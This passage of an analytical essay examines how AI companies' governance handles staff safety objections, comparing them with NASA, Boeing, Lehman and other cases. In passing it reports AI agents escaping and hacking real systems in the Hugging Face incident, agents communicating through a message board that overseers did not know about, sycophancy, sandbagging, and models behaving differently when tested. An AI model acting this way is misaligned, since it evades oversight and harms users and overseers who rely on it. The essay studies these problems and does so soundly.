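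These affect each other. Suppose an employee thinks that speaking up has a chance *a* of preventing an accident, and that preventing it would be worth *B* to them. Speaking up also carries a chance *r* of losing a job worth *L*. An employee who weighs only these things will speak if

$$aB > rL$$

Suppose the benefit of a successful objection, *B*, is $2 million, the loss from dismissal, *L*, is $3 million in unvested shares, the chance of being heard, *a*, is 5 percent, and the risk of dismissal, *r*, is 10 percent. The employee compares an expected benefit of $100,000 with an expected loss of $300,000 and keeps quiet. Better protection would make the expected benefit larger than the expected loss if it cut the risk of dismissal to 3 percent. A rule that raised the chance of being heard to 20 percent would do the same, even if the risk of dismissal didn't change.

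Giving everybody a veto could block most safe launches. If 30 people had one and each independently objected to one safe launch in 20, they would block almost 80 percent of safe launches. A right to a short delay is more practical. The objector gets a few days and a hearing from somebody senior, and the company loses little if the objection is wrong.

### An objection at OpenAI

If an OpenAI researcher finds that a new model is better at hacking than its safeguards can handle, the test results go to the company's Safety Advisory Group under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The group judges how dangerous the model is and how much risk remains after safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides whether to launch.

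A researcher's objection to a launch can be weakened or overruled at several points. The researcher's managers may soften the finding before the advisory group sees it. The group's chair makes its final decisions and can side with the other members. If the group recommends against launching, the chief executive can launch anyway. The chief executive can also decide without waiting for the group, which cannot "filibuster". Company leaders appoint the chair and members to one-year terms, and might not reappoint an adviser who opposed popular launches.

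The group's remit is also fairly narrow. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and lists undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests only as subjects for further research. When testers found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o slightly off, their concern would have fallen outside this remit.

OpenAI does better on record-keeping. It promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This gives later reviewers something to check, but a general justification doesn't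 have to answer the specific objection someone raised.

One clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Barkett and colleagues suggested that a company's standards are slipping if it loosens them in response to a rival's actions. The change would at least be public, but a researcher who objected on the basis of the old standard would find that it no longer applied.

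The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's chief executive. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* in September 2024 that the committee could delay launches over safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general, who had to review OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, made the committee's power to halt a release part of the terms. This power is the strongest check on a launch at OpenAI, but it works only if the committee hears about a dispute in time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee is promised "visibility into processes", but nobody is required to report an overruled objection before launch. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release.

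OpenAI has been changing these rules while using them. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, apparently before the rewrite was finished, that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It launched the model that month with stronger safeguards.

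It is also unclear how much influence the safety staff have. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An earlier head of that team, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". One anonymous former colleague's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that having a formal committee may matter less than whether the chief executive listens to someone on it.

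Two newer measures could help a dissenter more than another committee would. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, although OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and is still writing the rules. The second measure, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, is a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, so technical difficulty is no longer an excuse for not stopping. Like OpenAI's new incident rules, the system still depends on the judgment of the person who makes the decision.

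### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangerous capabilities, gives one named officer more power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group has. In the October 2024 version, reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision together. Either of them could apparently withhold approval. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any internal or outside feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect directors through a special class of share, but its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, or to a director if the complaint was about the officer.

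The best feature of these rules is that feedback goes to the board before the launch, so directors might see an objection in the objector's own words. The rules are weaker on independence. When Anthropic published that version of the policy, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He understood the models and was hard to ignore, but he also had a great deal to gain from their success. Anthropic has since changed the policy, including its promise to pause, so some details may now differ.

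The trust is a weaker check than it appears. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 prospectus shows that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through special Class F shares, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust will take charge only once enough founders leave. Mowshowitz also thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance but not so much to AI safety. If the founders rejected a researcher's objection, the researcher could appeal to the trust, but the founders could overrule it with enough employee support.

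Employees don't always side with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its most drastic power and dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute was more about trust in Altman than about any one model. Still, a board that wants to stop a launch has to reckon with employees whose shares may lose value without it.

Google DeepMind's rules are harder for outsiders to follow. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a warning level triggered a response plan, which one or more internal bodies had to approve, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. OpenAI's advisers have no such power of approval. But the framework did not set out how a researcher could appeal, or what would happen if the councils and Google's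 leadership disagreed. DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure without success.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the objection | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety councils |
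| Who makes the decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and the officer | The councils, under Google's leadership |
| Who can reverse it | The board and its safety committee | The board, most of whose members the trust can elect | Google's leadership |
| Where the check is weakest | Leaders appoint the advisers and can ignore them | The founders and employees can overrule the trust | Nobody outside the company has a say |

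All three sets of rules are better than what Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, but not obviously better than NASA's after the *Columbia* accident. At that time, a chief engineer who dissented belonged to a separate technical authority, and the administrator overruled him in public.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Formal rights are less useful if people expect to lose their jobs for using them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) notes that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its outside investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

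OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told NPR, the American radio network whose story WNYC republished, that the three had broken the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the three's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

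In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the company's then-current norms while it was still working out its policies for the investigation. Korbak said that his job was to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had done so. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information,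 a news site.

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rule each of them broke or whether anybody had warned them. The employees are the only source for the account of their last conversations. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them. METR declined to comment, and none of the three answered NPR's requests for an interview.

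Both accounts could be partly right. People doing unusual work with outsiders, under rules still being written, might well share something the company regards as confidential. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets and can't let employees decide for themselves what to disclose. The best evidence about its motives would be how it treats similar breaches by people who don't work on safety, but only OpenAI has those records. If an engineer who opened an executive's email by mistake would normally get a reminder, the breach doesn't explain why OpenAI dismissed Wang.

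Whoever is right, an employee who sees a safety researcher walked out of the building and can't find out which rule was broken will raise their estimate of *r*. OpenAI could lower that estimate by publishing its rules for working with outside groups, as the three asked, without revealing anything about their cases.

In 2024 a group of current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. That year OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo about weak security. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the company told him the memo was why he was fired and not just warned. OpenAI said that his concerns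 did not lead to his departure.

### Does formal power change decisions?

The best evidence comes from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were. A bank scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer who was part of top management and was paid well relative to the chief executive. Pay is a better sign of who matters in a company than an organization chart. During the 2008 crisis, banks that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

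The reporting line also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. OpenAI's advisory group reports to the company's leaders, which looks more like the arrangement at the banks that did worse.

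These are correlations, and a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans. If so, giving a reckless bank the same officer would change little. Using the index from a year earlier rules out the possibility that the losses changed the score, but a cautious culture could still have produced both the high score and the low losses. A senior title and a large staff were not enough at Lehman. Bank risk officers could also support their arguments with data, because such losses had happened many times before. An AI researcher worried about an unprecedented disaster has much less data.

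There is less good research on stop-work authority, the rule in many dangerous industries that any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe. Companies like the rule and rarely test it against an alternative. It can fail when workers have been persuaded that a warning is harmless. Workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig had the right to stop work in April 2010, but the crew misread a pressure test and carried on, and the blowout killed 11 people.

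In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord that calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car leaves that station. Workers pull the cord often, so pulling it takes no courage. An AI company might copy this by making brief pauses routine. Somebody who has already paused ten training runs for an hour each will find it much easier to pause another than somebody who has never done it.

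Studies of whistleblowing mostly show how it harms the whistleblower. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Whistleblowers who fared better may have stayed anonymous, so the true figure could be lower. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference suggests that incentives work, though health care differs from other industries in many ways. The reward would also be hard to copy for AI safety, because preventing a disaster doesn't recover any money to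 share.

### Support from colleagues and outsiders

A lone dissenter is easy to ignore or fire, but more than a thousand are not. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, when a GitHub user copied the list that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later, the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signers who worked at OpenAI.

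The letter is better evidence of widespread concern than a few anonymous interviews, but it was fairly safe to sign. It asked a government to prepare for slowing down and did not ask any company to stop. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Employees take little risk when they sign what their chief executive has signed, yet almost a quarter of the early signers withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity. The letter gave nobody a new right to stop a launch, but it let worried employees find out how many colleagues agreed with them.

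Independent evaluators working inside a company could hear of disputes that the public would not. In September Altman promised to give such evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has made a similar commitment. To investigate an incident properly, METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's earlier review of the main AI companies documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. But access depends on the company's goodwill. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that the company may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators also need employees to talk to them frankly, so Korbak's account of his dismissal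 matters even to people with no view on whether it was fair.

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on what is being done. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection would be valuable to employees in those roles, but it does not cover reports to newspapers or to nonprofits such as METR.

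Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. They had no power to order either, and OpenAI released its next model about two weeks later.

The White House set the nearest deadlines in a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline may face little consequence beyond embarrassment.

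The companies will choose their auditors a month before anybody settles the minimum standards, which is a little odd. Most of these companies already have safety staff, but an internal team does not help much unless it can delay a launch. The standards could still make a difference if they covered decision rights. For example, whenever an executive overrules a written safety objection, the company could be required to send its auditor the objection and the executive's reasons before launch. This would add almost no work when nobody objects, and it would make an executive who overrules an objection explain the decision to someone who doesn't work for them.

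## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they generalize

A rule that makes executives answer objections helps only if objections otherwise tend to get lost or overruled. The table compares the nine cases on the five questions. NASA after *Columbia* and the pair of destroyed firms take up two rows each because each covers two separate decisions.

| Case | Who doubted | What they knew | Who decided | What the decision maker had heard | What a halt would have cost | Main mechanism |
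|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | The coldest flight had far more soot behind its seals | Managers at Thiokol, then at NASA | Thiokol's managers heard everything, NASA's top officials nothing | A few hours, or many winter launches if the limit became a rule | Normalization of deviance |
| *Discovery*, 2006 | NASA's safety chief and chief engineer | Foam could damage the shuttle again | NASA's administrator | Both objections | Time needed to finish the space station | Formal dissent without a veto |
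| Starliner, 2024 (stopped) | Engineers at NASA | Thrusters had failed, and nobody could quantify the risk | NASA's leaders | The doubts and the test results | Months of waiting for two astronauts, and a setback for Boeing | Burden of proof put back on those who wanted to fly |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A few Boeing employees | MCAS might depend on one sensor and activate repeatedly | Boeing's managers and the FAA | Very little, by their own account | Simulator training, and up to $391 million owed to Southwest | Incentives against raising concerns |
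| Shoreham (stopped by outsiders) | Mostly people outside the company | Costs kept rising, and evacuation looked impossible | LILCO, until local governments refused | Both problems | A huge loss, and perhaps the company | Escalation of commitment |
| Lehman Brothers | The chief risk officer and two senior executives | Risks were growing much too fast | The chief executive and close colleagues | The objections, but not the worst stress test | Deals lost to rivals | Limits that executives could raise |
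| OceanGate | Two directors | The hull needed more testing, and later it cracked | The chief executive | Nearly everything, in person | Cancelled trips and refunds | An overconfident leader whom nobody overruled |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | The model "felt" slightly off | Not public | A vague version of the worry | A few weeks with the old version | A measured benefit outweighed an unmeasured worry |
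| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Two employees, and later on-call staff | Monitoring was thin, and agents were using a message board | Executives, on-call staff and response leaders | Executives had read the emails; response leaders did not know about the board | Probably a few days of testing | Structural secrecy |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 (stopped) | OpenAI's researchers | The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests | OpenAI's leaders | The test results | A delay of some weeks | A measured fault and a cheap alternative |
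| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Employees, including the head of alignment science | A general argument, not a fault in one model | Anthropic's leaders | The argument, which they published | Ground lost to rivals | Most of the harm would fall on other people |

Structural secrecy is the most common problem. At NASA, Boeing, Lehman and OpenAI, someone had a fact that the decision makers needed but did not get. The burden of proof also fell on the doubters in the *Challenger* teleconference, the search for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing, the early arguments about Starliner and the GPT-4o launch.

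Production pressure is present almost everywhere, so it is a weaker explanation than it seems. NASA badly wanted a second working spacecraft in 2024, and OpenAI had planned an October launch for GPT-6.1, but both stopped.

Each of the other mechanisms was the main cause in only one case. Past spending was the main cause only at Shoreham, and only Boeing had employees who checked its product for the regulator while depending on Boeing for promotion.

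In the Starliner and GPT-6.1 cases, the doubters who won inside their organizations had solid evidence that reached the people in charge, and those people had an acceptable alternative. Each of these conditions seems to matter. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had an easy alternative, waiting until the afternoon, but could not quantify the danger. Boeing had a worrying simulator result that apparently never reached the programme's head engineer. In 2006 NASA's administrator heard both objections in full, but had no other vehicle that could finish the station. The two organizations where doubters won were also under close outside scrutiny, and two wins are too few to show which of these conditions made the difference.

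### Disasters make warnings easy to find

After a disaster, investigators look for warnings about the part that failed. Congressional staff found several about MCAS in Boeing's records, but nobody has counted the worries in those records about parts that turned out to work.

Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes how people who study accidents dwell on what an operator did wrong and forget to ask what made sense at the time. Few people remember Rockwell's ambiguous warning about ice before the *Challenger* launch, because the ice did no harm. If the ice had destroyed the shuttle, that warning would be well known, and the engineers' worry about the seals might get little attention.

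A list of disasters can't show how well staff warnings predict disaster, because it leaves out the launches that staff objected to and that went fine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 of 1,000 launches end in disaster and that staff objected to 9 of those 10. If staff objected to 250 launches in all, the disaster rate was 3.6 percent for those launches and about 0.1 percent for the rest, so managers should have listened. If staff objected to 900, the rate was 1 percent with or without an objection, so the warnings didn't help predict which launches would fail.

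To tell these worlds apart, somebody would have to start with comparable warnings, including the ones that managers heeded and the ones that proved groundless, follow each to see what happened, and count the results. No such count seems to exist for AI companies or for any of the older organizations in the table.

The closest comparison comes from drug regulation. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the files on all 174 new drugs the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. Staff or leaders had a recorded disagreement in 42 files (24 percent), and in 12 (7 percent) they disagreed about whether to approve the drug. The FDA attached further study requirements or a risk management plan to 11 of those 12 approvals, so dissenters who lost may still have gained some concessions.

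This finding is a useful corrective to the disaster stories because it suggests that approving a product over an internal objection is fairly common. But MacGregor and colleagues looked only at approved drugs, so they missed every case in which an objection prevented approval. They also did not check whether the 12 disputed drugs later caused more harm than the others, which would be the most useful thing to know.

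Studies disagree on whether the FDA is usually more cautious than its outside advisers when the two differ. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, reports that it was. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, reports that the FDA departed from 25 of 207 votes on first approvals, and that in 20 of the 25 it approved a drug its advisers had voted against. Some committees that voted no had advised waiting for trial results, so a later approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA ignored them.

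The same review describes better evidence on production pressure than any single disaster can provide. After a 1992 law gave the FDA deadlines, its approvals bunched up just before them, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems once they were on sale. This may be because difficult drugs take longer to review and are also riskier. But the finding covers ordinary decisions as well as bad ones, so it avoids much of the selection problem.

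The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted formal dissents by its staff for years. NRC (2014) reported that staff had challenged established agency positions 28 times since 2004 and that it had decided 24 of those cases. In a staff survey, 18 percent worried that using the process could affect their careers, and another 46 percent weren't sure. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten or fewer formal dissents a year, including those against draft decisions, out of thousands of decisions.

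These numbers are hard to interpret. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a report for the NRC, Harrison (2018) wrote that the number of disagreements staff settle informally is "not measurable" and that formal dissents can rise for good or bad reasons. An AI company with ten recorded objections might have a worse model than a company with none, or its staff might be less afraid to speak.

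### Are accidents inevitable?

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether a well-run organization can avoid disaster indefinitely. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that it could not do so with some technologies. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open, instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

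Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anybody has time to understand it. Backups may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. They can also make people overconfident, as *Challenger*'s second O-ring did.

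Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were more optimistic. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organizations. According to Weick and colleagues, people in these organizations constantly look for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to experience. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

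*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both sides, and most of its criticisms seem right. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, but airliners have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing among the safest, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly by their accident rates, which would make his theory circular.

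The optimists had chosen organizations with good records, so they could not show that the practices they saw had produced those records. The disaster cases have a similar selection problem, since they were chosen for their failures. Air traffic control is also less tightly coupled than it looks, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart. Researchers watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the navy could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. People in these organizations also knew nearly everything technical about their work, which had changed slowly for decades.

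Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *Testing Organisation Man* (2012), an article about the book, explains that this was a hard test for Perrow's theory because avoiding an accident had the highest priority, everybody would suffer if one happened, and the military had disciplined staff and plenty of money.

Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off an alarm at a Wisconsin air base that wrongly signalled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators spotted a satellite near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and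 they briefly reported a real attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory did better, because luck and individual common sense had prevented disaster at least as much as the safety system had. But he also credited the military with more success than anyone should reasonably have expected, in a passage Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Leveson and colleagues point out that one can read the same close calls as evidence of a robust system, because something stopped each of them. I think neither reading is clearly better. A close call is evidence that a particular safeguard failed, but to judge the whole system one also needs to know how many independent safeguards remained.

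### What each theory implies for AI companies

If Perrow's theory applies to AI companies, a better safety culture will reduce accidents only up to a point. Hundreds of agents acting together at machine speed look both complex and tightly coupled. Another layer of monitoring could even make things worse, because every extra precaution adds complexity, a point made in *On the Brink*, The American Scholar's review of a book on nuclear accidents. In that case, companies should focus on loosening the coupling, e.g. by cutting off internet access during training, as OpenAI did before resuming it on 1 October.

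If the high reliability researchers are right, companies with similar models should have quite different accident records, depending on how they treat small anomalies. So far OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. This slightly favours Perrow, but companies differ in how hard they look and how much they disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public databases of AI incidents usually leave out sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning, that would help explain what went wrong. A fair comparison of companies would need these records.

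The carrier example is more encouraging for AI than Leveson and colleagues' criticism might suggest. They argue that a junior sailor can safely have the power to call off a landing because calling it off almost always makes things safer. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. Pausing a training run is more like calling off a carrier landing, since a paused model can't do much harm and the company can restart the run. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on is more like abandoning a landing at a busy airport. This is another reason to give staff the right to stop work early, before others rely on the model.

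### Two attempts to apply accident research to AI

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate simultaneously at AI companies. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, but researchers who set out to apply a concept usually find it.

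The AI cases support part of this argument. OpenAI's executives answered a safety concern by talking about the schedule, and its response leaders did not know what the on-call staff had discovered. The cases offer less evidence of false assurance from past success. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because of good results on tests that didn't cover the fault, and nothing public suggests that anyone cited earlier safe launches as evidence that it was safe. "Erosion" also doesn't fit AI oversight well, because that oversight was never strong and California has recently increased it.

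Barkett and colleagues treat the Hugging Face attack as proof that the danger is no longer hypothetical. It proves that agents can escape, but an escape alone doesn't show that a company's standards had slipped. Their test for distinguishing learning from slipping standards gives mixed results here. OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack, but it also has the clause that lets it loosen safeguards in response to a rival, though having the clause doesn't mean OpenAI has used it.

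*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws broader lessons from past disasters. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts things into categories.) Its six lessons are that organizations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to operators. One of its examples closely resembles Lehman. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, it changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

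The lesson that safe parts can make an unsafe system fits AI especially well. Each of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o looked beneficial when tested separately, but the model flattered people when the changes were combined. Leveson and colleagues give a similar example. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as specified. The legs sent a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as a landing, so it shut off the engines.

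Kroll and colleagues also describe a remedy that large software companies already use. Under an "error budget", leaders agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and they delay new features if it exceeds that limit. Executives can still override the rule, but they have to accept a formal review afterwards. This is a promising model for AI launches because leaders set the limit before anyone has a launch to defend. It will be harder to apply to catastrophic risk than to downtime, which a company can count in minutes and which costs it money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the pressure has to come from outside the firm.

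They reject the focus on existential risk, which they think draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Their lessons don't depend on this view, because a company that ignores evidence of bias to meet a deadline could ignore evidence of sabotage for the same reason. But they chose a failure to illustrate each lesson, so they can't say how often organizations with these habits avoid disaster. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe the failures a safety practice prevented.

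*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on successes instead, recommending that AI researchers adopt the habits of high reliability organizations. The habits are probably good, but the recommendation has the same weakness as the original research on those organizations.

### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA's engineers departed from a written standard that allowed no damage to the seals, whereas AI companies often have no standard. OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy in April 2025, so nobody had to waive one. The main danger in a young industry may be that current practice becomes the standard by default. Comparing each new exception with the original rule can't prevent that when there is no original rule.

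AI systems are also harder to inspect than hardware. An engineer could measure a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch, while a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Barkett and colleagues concede that this difference makes their analogy imperfect, but argue that it is a reason for more concern. That seems right for hidden faults, but the doubters also have worse evidence, which makes overruling them more forgivable in some cases.

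AI release cycles are much shorter. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only about 50 working days after GPT-6 Astra, while an objection to a draft decision at the NRC has historically taken 59 working days to resolve. A formal dissent process doesn't have to be that slow. The NRC now aims for 11 to 15 working days, and two trials averaged 7.5, although two trials are little evidence of whether the reviews were any good. Speed also helps when a product has to be withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, whereas Boeing's customers flew the 737 MAX for months after the first crash.

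The most hopeful difference is that people at AI companies talk openly about catastrophe, whereas no one at Boeing was publishing essays on how the 737 MAX might kill people. An employee with a specific worry can therefore expect some colleagues to take it seriously. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same. Constant general warnings may also make a specific one harder to notice. An executive who has heard for years that AI could end the world may not react much to a report of an unexpected message board.

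### Twenty launches

Even a company that usually listens will eventually make a mistake if it launches often enough. Suppose that each launch carries a 5 percent chance that managers override a sound objection. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one such override in 20 launches is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The 5 percent is an assumption. The FDA's 7 percent is loosely comparable, but nobody knows how many of those 12 objections were sound. An override also need not lead to disaster. If one in 20 of these overrides led to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over the 20 launches would be about 5 percent.

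Independence is doubtful too, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 64 percent:

| How the chance of an override behaves | Chance of at least one in 20 launches |
|---|---|
| 5 percent every time | 64% |
| Starts at 5 percent and rises by half a percentage point with each launch | 87% |
| Starts at 5 percent and falls by a quarter of a point with each launch | 41% |
| Half of companies never do it, and the other half do it 10 percent of the time | 44% |

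The chance rises if every uneventful launch makes people more relaxed, as happened with the O-rings, or if one company's launch pressures others to launch. It falls if companies learn from their own close calls or a rival's.

In the last row, the average is still 5 percent per launch, but the overrides are concentrated in the careless companies. A company that went 20 launches without overriding a sound objection would then have an 89 percent chance of being one of the careful ones, up from 50 percent. Outsiders can't make this calculation today, because AI companies don't publish the objections their staff raise or what became of them.
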